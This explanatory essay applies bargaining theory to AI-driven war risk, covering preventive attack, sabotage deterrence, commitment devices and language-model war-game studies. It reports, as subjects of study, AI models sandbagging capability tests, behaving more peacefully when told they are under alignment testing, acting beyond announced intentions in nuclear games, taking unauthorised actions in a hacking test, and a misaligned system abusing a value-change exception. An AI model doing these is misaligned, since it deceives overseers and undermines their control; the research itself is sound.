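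The third condition is the easiest to doubt. An aligned system in this model cares about people's welfare, but it need not care about honesty or accept being halted. A system that valued honesty highly would have a reason not to hide its abilities, and one that was indifferent to being halted would gain nothing by hiding them. Mohseni notes that researchers can already make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. This shows that the models can hide their abilities, but not that they are inclined to. The Astra models did not hide their ability to break into Zero Energy. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the system may lack the ability or be hiding it.

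Governments could have a similar motive to hide their strength. If one state threatens to bomb a rival's data centres once the rival's AI passes some level of ability, the rival has a reason to keep its best systems secret. The first state may then think the rival is weak and make the low offer from the first example, which a strong rival would reject. A threat meant to prevent a dangerous build-up could therefore make war through misjudgment more likely.

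### Evaluation, inspection and incident reports

One remedy is a reliable test of B's strength. If q is 0.3, a perfect test would let A offer 0.2 to a weak B and 0.5 to a strong one. A would then expect 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, compared with 0.65 without the test. The gain of 0.06 equals the expected loss from war without the test, which is a 30% chance of destroying 0.2.

An imperfect test can also help. If it never mistakes a weak B for a strong one but misses one strong B in five, the risk of war falls from 30% to 6%. The same test can be harmful if A already thinks that B is probably strong. If q is 0.7, A offers 0.5 without a test and there is no war. With the test, only 32% of the Bs that appear weak are strong, so A makes them the low offer and the risk of war rises to 14%. A still wants the test because it expects to gain from it. In this model, war results from mistaking a strong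 opponent for a weak one, which is the error that concealment produces. The setup error in the Zero Energy test probably had the opposite effect, making the models look stronger than they were.

Independent evaluation is the most developed of these remedies. AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), and it had no stake in whether OpenAI's models passed. But it designed its harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of a British intelligence agency. The Chinese government might reasonably doubt that such an institute would publish everything it learned about an ally's most powerful systems. Goldstein also recommends measuring the abilities that matter most in military conflict and running war games with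 AI systems. The results would be more useful than ordinary test scores for both preventing and planning a war.

Mutual inspection would let each government check the other's systems, but it raises the same problem Japan faced in 1904. Suppose that inspecting a strong B reveals enough about its methods and defences to cut its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5. War is now worth only 0.4 to B, and A can reduce its offer from 0.5 to 0.4. B will refuse the inspection unless it trusts A not to do this. A weak B may also refuse, to avoid losing the higher offer A would make only to an opponent it thought was strong, so A cannot tell much from a refusal. The problem is severe for hacking, because an opponent who learns which flaw an attacker plans to use can repair it. Tests on simulated networks reduce the problem, since a system can show its ability without its owner naming any real targets.

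Incident reports are less likely to expose a hidden advantage, because whoever writes them can leave out an incident that revealed one. AISI has published a report about an AI agent that took unauthorised actions during a routine hacking test. Exchanging such reports would reduce the ignorance that governments and companies share about how AI systems behave in conditions their developers didn't plan for.

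When AI systems might hide their abilities, Mohseni recommends that people not base the decision to halt a system on capability alone. If people also had good evidence about a system's goals, a capable and aligned system could show its strength without being halted. Better detection would also discourage hiding. In the example above, if hiding lowers a system's payoff by 0.2, it stops being worthwhile once the test catches more than 80% of the systems that try it.

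Whether revealing B's strength would provoke an attack depends on whether A and B can rely on each other to keep a deal. In the simple model, B's strength changes how much B gets, but A always has an offer that B will accept. This no longer holds if A expects B to become stronger and break the agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that, before one state develops AI far beyond human ability, commitment problems add more to the risk of war than private information does. An inspection that found B weak now but likely to be strong next year could give A a reason to attack at once.

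## Shifting power and preventive attack between states

A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may attack now because it expects to be weaker later. This is called a preventive attack. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when neither side has information the other lacks.

Powell looked for such an explanation because private information accounts poorly for some wars. He writes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and by then each side usually knows well what the other can do. In the 1930s, the British government became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

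### A two-period example

Suppose states A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the prize in every remaining period. A would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second.

If A fights immediately, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and B can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Without a war, they would have 2 to share, so both would gain from any deal that gave A between 1.5 and 1.7 over the two periods.

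B cannot make such a deal believable. It can give A at most the whole prize in the first period. In the second, A could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so B has no reason to offer more. Peace is worth at most 1.1 to A, so A attacks. B would be willing to promise A 0.6 in the second period, because keeping 0.4 is better than the 0.3 it expects from war. But A knows that when the second period came, B could keep 0.9 by breaking the promise.

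This assumes that B makes the offers in the second period, as the rising side does in Powell's later model. A would attack even if it could bargain much harder, because B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting in the second period and would never accept less. That leaves at most 0.3 for A, or 1.3 over both periods, which is still below 1.5.

A would have no motive to attack if it were sure of getting at least 0.5 in the second period. If the shift in power were smaller, so that A's later chance of winning was 0.6, A could get 0.5 by threatening war, without any promise from B. If the shift is larger, someone has to guarantee A's share. One proposed guarantee is foreign shareholding in AI companies, provided that the host government could not take the shares back.

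Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the rising side's gain in power, meaning what it could secure by fighting, is larger than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, B's power rises by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while peace saves only 0.2. Speed matters because B can hand over only what exists in each period. If the same shift took many periods, B would have many more prizes to compensate A with.

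Outsiders can sometimes help. If a third party lent B 0.4, B could give A 1.4 in the first period and 0.1 in the second, as much in total as A expects to get from war. B could repay the loan and still have 0.5 left. Powell mentions capital markets and foreign aid as possible sources of help, but a lender would need some way to make a newly powerful B repay.

A more destructive war would also remove A's motive. If fighting did 0.6 of damage to A instead of 0.1, war would be worth 1 to it, no more than peace. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage. A declining state would then attack a nuclear rival only if it thought it could limit the retaliation, or if it feared something worse than losing the prize, such as its own destruction.

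### First strikes and strategic territory

Powell finds the same mechanism at work when striking first gives an advantage, because a side that waits in effect hands power to the other. Suppose A and B are equally strong and must divide a prize worth 1, but whichever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning. If war costs each side 0.1, each expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division can give both that much.

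A disputed resource can also be a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, so a state that gives up part of it will be weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon showed that this need not lead to war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, because the stronger side can then make a long series of small demands. Powell adds that war can follow when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, changes the balance suddenly.

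The theory that shifting power causes wars is better developed than the evidence for it. Powell says the strongest statistical support comes from American state politics, where parties that expected to lose power were more likely to make their policies hard to reverse. He also acknowledges that the shifts his model requires may seem implausibly large, partly because a declining side can often offset its losses by spending more on arms. AI is worrying because some people expect it to produce a shift that large.

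### Whether AI could shift power fast enough

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this expectation the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think AI systems will soon do most AI research, so a small lead will keep growing. The leader would then reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and use it to design weapons and defences that could easily disarm any rival.

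One supporter, Leopold Aschenbrenner, proposed that the United States wait until it was clearly winning and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on its AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in its affairs. This resembles B's promise of 0.6 in the second period. China would have to trust the United States to keep its word when nothing compelled it to, and China's best chance to attack would come before the deal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war.

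Fearon doubts that AI would bring such dominance. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a nearly perfect missile defence. In an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Even brilliant designs would also have to go through procurement and production before they changed the balance of power.

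Slow procurement hampers the defender too. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They add that the first submarine of a new class, begun in 2020, should be ready in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. If AI found a weakness in these systems, the United States might not be able to fix it in time. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, but admit that this could start an arms race. In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they took little comfort from this because a country that had made one would keep it secret.

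Fearon's argument seems stronger for the next few years, because an attacker would need to find nearly every weapon the defender could use to retaliate. It is weaker as a prediction about superintelligence, whose abilities nobody can yet describe.

### How likely an attack is

Estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict over AI differ widely. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high end and Zachary Burdette and his RAND colleagues at the low end. Burdette and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI could cause the next big war but probably won't.

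Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, list the conditions that push states towards preventive war and ask how far each applies to AI. They find that the odds of attack depend heavily on what leaders believe. Discussing a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the newsletter Import AI raised the concern that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it but could also give them a reason to attack.

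Rendall and colleagues think the danger may be lower for now because policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The two-period example shows how such doubt could prevent an attack. Suppose A thinks there is only a 25% chance that its odds of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.2. If they do not fall, it can still get 0.7 in the second period. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 1.55, slightly more than war. A attacks only if it thinks the chance is more than one in three.

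Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence may not last. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Disbelief also has a downside, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence will probably neglect the danger of losing control of it.

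An attack would also face practical obstacles. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting such a war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

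A war over AI might instead begin in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Its disputed status already raises fears of war between China and the United States, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous. Taiwan resembles the Golan Heights in Powell's analysis because whoever controls its chip factories gains an advantage in later disputes. Either government might accept a compromise over the island alone but reject one that also decided who led in AI. An attacker that could not capture the factories intact might still hope to deny their output to its rival.

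An AI race could also increase the advantage of striking first, or at least the fear that such an advantage exists. Faster automation of warfare would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state that feared for its nuclear forces might hand launch decisions to machines, much as the Soviet Union prepared to do with its "dead hand" system. A state that discovered or suspected a hidden cyberattack on its command network would have reason to fire while it still could.

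### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattack and other interference, so each major power can threaten to disable any project that might give a rival dominance. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to make it stable, not calling for attacks.

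In the two-period example, sabotage gives A an alternative to war. Suppose it lowers A's payoff by 0.05 and, if it succeeds, keeps A's later odds at 0.8. Successful sabotage is then worth 1 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 1.65 to A, compared with 1.5 from war. But if sabotage works only half the time, it is worth an average of 1.35, and A prefers war. Even if B never retaliates, sabotage has to work at least three times in four to be worth as much to A as war.

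The threat of sabotage may not be such a reliable deterrent. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. If sabotage only slowed B down, the delay could still be useful, since slower shifts in power are less dangerous in Powell's model. But A would need to repeat the sabotage each time B recovered. A would also have trouble deciding when to act, because it would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a data centre was training a useful product or a system that could dominate the world. A nuclear missile launch, by contrast, is hard to mistake for anything else. *Against racing to AGI* is more hopeful about deterrence, and suggests that it might be a better choice than racing if carefully designed.

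Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, opposes having great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack one another. He recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, concentrate on resilience. They want the United States to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Part of this preparation is developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In Powell's terms, good defences would make A's odds fall less when B pulled ahead, but they would not help a state already too far behind to build them.

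### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest ask whether the leading state could reassure its rivals directly. They imagine that the United States is about to get AI that could threaten another country's survival, and that it wants to convince that country that it would never use the AI in this way. The benefit to the United States would be a lower risk of preventive war. Words alone are cheap, so the authors examine four kinds of costly signal:

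- A state ties its hands when it arranges to pay a price if it breaks its promise. A president could make a public vow, for example, and so risk blame at home and abroad for breaking it.
- Sunk costs are payments that a state makes at once and never recovers, whatever it does later.
- Instalment costs are payments that a state must keep making whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad.
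- Reducible costs resemble a deposit. The state pays at the start but can recover some or all of the money by keeping its promise.

Sunk and instalment costs cannot prove that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state would be willing to pay more. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and an aggressive American government would value world dominance at 100. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 110, because avoiding the war would also let it achieve dominance.

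Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they penalize a government for breaking its promise. In this example, the penalty would have to be at least 100. Even an aggressive government would then gain nothing by attacking, so the rival would not need to know whether the government was aggressive.

Such a large penalty is hard to arrange. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited from the breach. Other countries could do little to punish a state that had just become able to dominate them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because a penalty that looks severe today may mean little to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger.

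Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit of AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the intended victim at the same time. The deposit's value would also have to grow with the American economy. As an alternative, they suggest pledging things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

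A state's intentions can change as well as its power. A restrained president may lose the next election, or become less restrained when dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that the United States will turn aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from American domination. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate a 10% chance. Few governments could be 90% confident that another country's leaders will not be aggressive decades from now.

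### Removing the option to attack

The surest reassurance would be to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that refuse to use them even when their own government orders it. If a rival were certain the guarantee would hold, America's intentions would no longer matter to it.

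That certainty is a long way off. Users can still get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's internal settings can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The rival would also have to be sure that no secret data centre was training a system without the restrictions. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

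Weapons could have built-in restrictions. In 1986 Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. But the owner might fake an attack to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. It would be easier to make a weapon switch off when it enters a rival's airspace, because that depends only on detecting its location. Another idea is to have military data centres lose power automatically if their owner strikes first. States have accepted a roughly similar penalty before. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a false alarm that disabled a country's defences would be far more dangerous than one that restored sanctions.

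The United States could begin with weaker measures that need no new technology. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more control over first strikes. The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack that machines completed in an afternoon. No single measure would satisfy a frightened rival, but Patell and Guest think that several together might.

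### How uncertainty makes reassurance easier

All these measures look weak against a rival that is sure the United States will gain, and wants to use, a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest consider this case unrealistically hard. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries.

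The probabilities behind these doubts multiply. Suppose the rival can tolerate a 10% risk of domination, as in the earlier example. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would gain a possible advantage, it can accept up to a 40% chance that the United States would then use that advantage to dominate it. A modest set of promises and laws might be enough to bring the rival's estimate of that last chance below 40%, though not below 10%. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promises need to last only until then.

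In earlier examples, uncertainty about strength led to war because A could make an offer that a strong B would refuse. Here it can prevent war, because A has less reason to risk war now to avoid a danger that may never arrive. The two effects can occur together, so secrecy about AI could make a rival less certain that it must attack and more likely to misjudge the result if it does. The calming effect would shrink as AI advanced. If one country's systems were visibly improving themselves, its rival's doubts would disappear just when peace depended most on the promises. Agreements therefore have a better chance if governments make them early, while nobody knows who will lead.

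### Racing and safety

A government that trusts neither sabotage nor promises may try to get ahead instead. Rendall and colleagues warn that this risks losing the race, provoking a war or losing control of AI. Racing takes time, money and people away from research on keeping AI systems under control. It also encourages secrecy, which makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials could come to accept a chance of more than 10% of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was defeat by a rival.

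Aschenbrenner replies that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety. That would be true if the lead were secure, but a rival that is trying to catch up makes slowing down look dangerous, and one that fears it cannot catch up has a reason to attack. As *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges, researchers may also need advanced systems to learn how to control them, so the extra time from a slower pace would not necessarily bring equal progress on safety.

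The United States and China may not yet be in a full race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to get there first, and the United States has loosened some controls on selling advanced chips to China. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. They think cooperation on safety research is more likely to succeed than a treaty to stop development, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Governments could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason, though a method that makes a rival's AI more reliable may also make it more useful in war.

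## AI systems that bargain and make threats for their owners

In the two-period example, A attacks because B cannot make a believable promise about the second period. B might be able to make one if it handed its later decisions to an AI system that A could inspect and nobody could reprogram. But such a system could commit to a demand as easily as to a promise, and committing to a demand can start a war that would not otherwise have happened.

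An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or acts for a state, company or person. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) describe a market in which delegates bargain over access to copyrighted works. They expect its failures to include conflict and collusion. Armed forces are more cautious about delegating to AI. Kenneth Payne of King's College London says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that AI models already advise human strategists.

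A government can dismiss a human negotiator or change that person's instructions overnight. If it can do the same to an AI delegate, a rival has little more reason to believe the AI's commitments than a human negotiator's. Giving up that power would make the commitments believable, but the government could no longer back down.

### DiGiovanni's model

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) considers two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that dispute a resource. Each eventually commits to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand or offer and what to do if bargaining fails, such as walking away or fighting. A program can respond to the other side's program. The model divides time at T, the moment when both systems first know which program the other has committed to.

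At any time before T, each system can do one of three things:

- It can commit to a complete program, or to some limit on its program, and try to prove this to the other side. The proof may take time to arrive.
- It can open or close a channel, such as a server that both sides trust, through which it learns about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to make commitments.

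After T, the systems tell each other their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If not, each system does what its program specifies for failed bargaining.

DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, so war in this model cannot result from one side hiding its strength. The model also leaves out third parties, and therefore any concern for reputation, and the choices of the systems' developers. It does not require the systems to read each other's code, commit at the same moment or have fixed abilities. Unlike models that look for an equilibrium, it does not assume that each system correctly predicts the other's program. DiGiovanni considers dropping that assumption one of the most important steps towards a good theory of AI bargaining.

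### Two demands for 60

Suppose the delegates of A and B have 100 units to divide. If they fail to agree, their owners fight at even odds for all of it, and each loses 20 in the process. Each owner can therefore expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a fight. Before talks begin, each delegate can stay flexible or bind itself to accept no less than 60. Two flexible delegates split the units equally. A flexible delegate that meets a bound one accepts 40, because its owner could expect only 30 from fighting. The table gives A's result first.

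| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A binds itself to 60 | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

The delegate that commits first, and tells the other side in time, gains 10 units at the other's expense, so both have a reason to hurry. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% before either has been able to verify what the other did. Neither successor can then give way, even though either side would do better by giving way than by fighting.

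This can happen even if neither delegate is reckless. If A's delegate thinks there is a chance r that B's will bind itself, binding is worth 60 − 30r and staying flexible is worth 50 − 10r, so binding is better whenever r is below one half. If each delegate thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will bind itself, both bind themselves and their owners go to war.

Delegates built on the same AI model may be especially likely to clash, because they tend to reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using one model, Sol, completed an average of 6 jobs. The average fell to 5.12 when all nine agents were given the same number and rose to 7.25 when each was given a different one. Different numbers did not help another model, Haiku, which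 made the same choice every time. Rival owners would find this remedy harder to use, since each would want its delegate to get the most favorable number.

The ability to commit helps when a party promises a concession, because the promise makes peace worth more to the other side. It also helps when both sides want to escape the same bad outcome. For example, two delegates that would each be tempted to cheat could commit to cooperate only with a delegate that had made the same commitment. But committing to a demand rules out possible settlements. If both sides initially prefer any share for A between 30 and 70 to war, they can settle anywhere in that range. If A then commits to accept no less than 60 and B commits to give A no more than 40, no settlement remains.

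### Conditional commitments

One remedy is an escape clause, under which each delegate demands 60 but becomes flexible again if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. Two delegates with this clause end up with 50 each. But if B's delegate knows that A's delegate has the clause, it can commit to 60 unconditionally and get it. DiGiovanni points out that systems may keep their unconditional demands for this reason.

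A tougher rule is to accept an equal split and fight anyone who insists on more. If B's delegate learns of this rule before binding itself to demand 60, it has no reason to do so, because it would get only 30 by insisting on 60 and can get 50 by agreeing to split equally. The rule fails if B's delegate has already bound itself. It also depends on both sides accepting that half is fair. If B believes it deserves 60 and its delegate will fight for that, the two sides go to war just as greedy ones would, even though each wants only what it considers fair.

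A's delegate could also block incoming information until it has committed. B's delegate would then gain nothing by committing first, because A's delegate would not know about it. But B's delegate can do the same, and if both commit without knowing what the other has done, they are quite likely to make incompatible demands.

### Agreed substitutes for fighting

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) looked for a remedy that does not require the parties to agree on what is fair. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits at least one party and harms none. The change is safe if this is true no matter how the delegates would otherwise have bargained.

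Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain that if A and B each expect 60 because they think their own delegate will win the race to commit, an equal split looks like a loss to both. Each may also pretend to expect 60 to get a better offer. A and B could still agree to replace war with something less destructive if their delegates reach deadlock.

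One substitute for war is a simulated war. The delegates bargain as usual, but if they deadlock, both sides honor the result of the simulation instead of fighting. At even odds, each side can expect 50 instead of the 30 it could expect from a real war. Powell's objection to lotteries applies here too. The loser still has an army, so the commitment to honor the result would have to be unbreakable. The simulation would also need accurate data about forces that both sides have reasons to hide.

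A substitute may only make a conflict less destructive. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems disagree about which values to give a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. They agree that if neither gives way, both will try to take over without using the device.

Making deadlock less harmful can encourage higher demands. If deadlock leads to a simulated war worth 50, a delegate whose rival has committed to demanding 60 does better by refusing than by accepting 40. Each delegate then prefers to commit to a high demand, whatever the other does. These higher demands are dangerous if one side has not joined the agreement, because they could then lead to a real war. B may also refuse to join if joining would make A's delegate more aggressive.

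DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Participation independence requires A's delegate to make the same demand it would have made if B had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that B would not take part. A delegate that demands 60 from everyone because it expects most rivals to take part can meet the first condition and fail the second. Researchers have not settled whether the second is necessary.

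The parties may also disagree about which substitute to use, which would revive the original dispute. For example, A might want a simulation that favours its navy and B one that favours its army. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that renegotiate after a deadlock. Under certain conditions, each party prefers to use them and ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely, which here means at least 40 instead of 30. The conditions are demanding. Each side must be able to verify how the other's program would have acted in other circumstances, and must not expect that rivals who refuse to renegotiate will bargain harder against it.

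Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid the incentive to demand more by adjusting all the outcomes together. The delegates play a symbolic version of the game, and binding commitments attach real actions and payments to each result. In the example, every peaceful settlement already uses all 100 units, so any improvement to those settlements has to come from outside. Suppose an investor pays 4 units if the delegates agree and collects 28 if they reach deadlock, and the owners never fight. With suitable payments between the owners, the possible results become:

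| Original result | Result with the investor |
|---|---|
| 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 52 |
| 40 | 44 |
| 30 | 36 |

Each new figure is 0.8 times the old one plus 12, so a delegate still gains by binding itself only if it thinks the other delegate is less than 50% likely to bind itself. The investor expects a profit if the chance of deadlock is above one in eight. But this gives the investor a reason to provoke deadlocks, and it is hard to see who could collect such a debt from a nuclear power.

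### Goals that attract threats

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives its delegate so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

Suppose A and B hold 50 units each. B's delegate threatens to destroy 20 of A's units, which would also lose B 20 units, unless A hands over 10. If A complies, A has 40 and B has 60. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, each has 30.

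A now makes its delegate dislike a certain kind of statue, which A itself does not mind. The delegate responds to a threat to build one as it would to a threat to destroy 20 units. If building the statue uses up only 19 of B's units, B does better to threaten that than to threaten destruction. If the delegate gives in, A still ends up with 40 and B with 60. If it refuses and B builds the statue, A keeps 50 and B has 31, so both are better off than with the 30 each that destruction would leave them.

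This works only if the delegate gives in to both kinds of threat equally often. If it gives in less often to threats involving the statue, B will go back to threatening A's property. If it gives in to them more often, B gains by making more threats. B must also be able to verify that the delegate really dislikes the statue.

DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if owners adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. If A plans to adopt a surrogate goal later, it may take a reckless bargaining position now because it no longer expects to suffer from the threats that follow.

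Ordinary safety rules could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, if a developer forbade the system to change its values without human approval, it could not adopt one after a war had killed everyone who could approve. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans, and thinks this would add minimal risk of misalignment. But a misaligned system might abuse the exception by passing off some other change to its values as a surrogate goal.

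DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but worries that earlier systems or their owners will make hasty commitments that rule out such improvements. Current models seem mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when researchers give them a lot of background.

### How language models decide about war

Experiments on language models and war have mostly tested which action a model chooses in a crisis, without giving it any way to commit itself in advance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies from 2024 in which most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably in war games, and some were more aggressive than national-security experts.

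*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested which considerations make a model choose war. It described five kinds of military intervention and varied seven facts about each, which gave 640 versions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each version 100 times, rating its willingness to invade from 0 to 100, and the average was about 35. High domestic support raised the score by 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9 and heavy civilian casualties by only 6. A closing window of opportunity, the motive for preventive attack, added about 1 point.

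The models' results differed widely, although Chupilkin called them remarkably consistent. In the only scenario all five models answered, average willingness ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A closing window of opportunity raised Claude's score by 19 points, and a better chance of victory lowered it by 8. All five models are now obsolete, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to current systems.

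A year later, Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, gave a simpler version to 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with an extra sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence cut average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 when it was included, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. A model that looks peaceful in an obvious safety test may therefore be less peaceful in use, although the prompts without the extra sentence were also plainly hypothetical.

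In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games that developed over many turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but usually went beyond them once a conflict turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. When there was a deadline, it won six of its eight games, and its median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000.

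The 95% figure in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) refers to nuclear threats and alerts, not the use of weapons. Still, each model used tactical nuclear weapons in well over half of its games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Random accidents in the simulation twice escalated GPT-5.2's less severe choices to all-out war.

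Threats in Payne's games led to escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when each side found the other credible. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. This resembles the deadlock between two delegates that both demand 60, except that these models could have conceded. But every game ended with a winner and a loser, which may have given the models less reason to compromise than a real dispute would.

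Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when models made a single decision. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the wording and the country involved, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time and nuclear threats between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the model. They chose either nuclear use or nuclear threats in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect those countries' actual policies.

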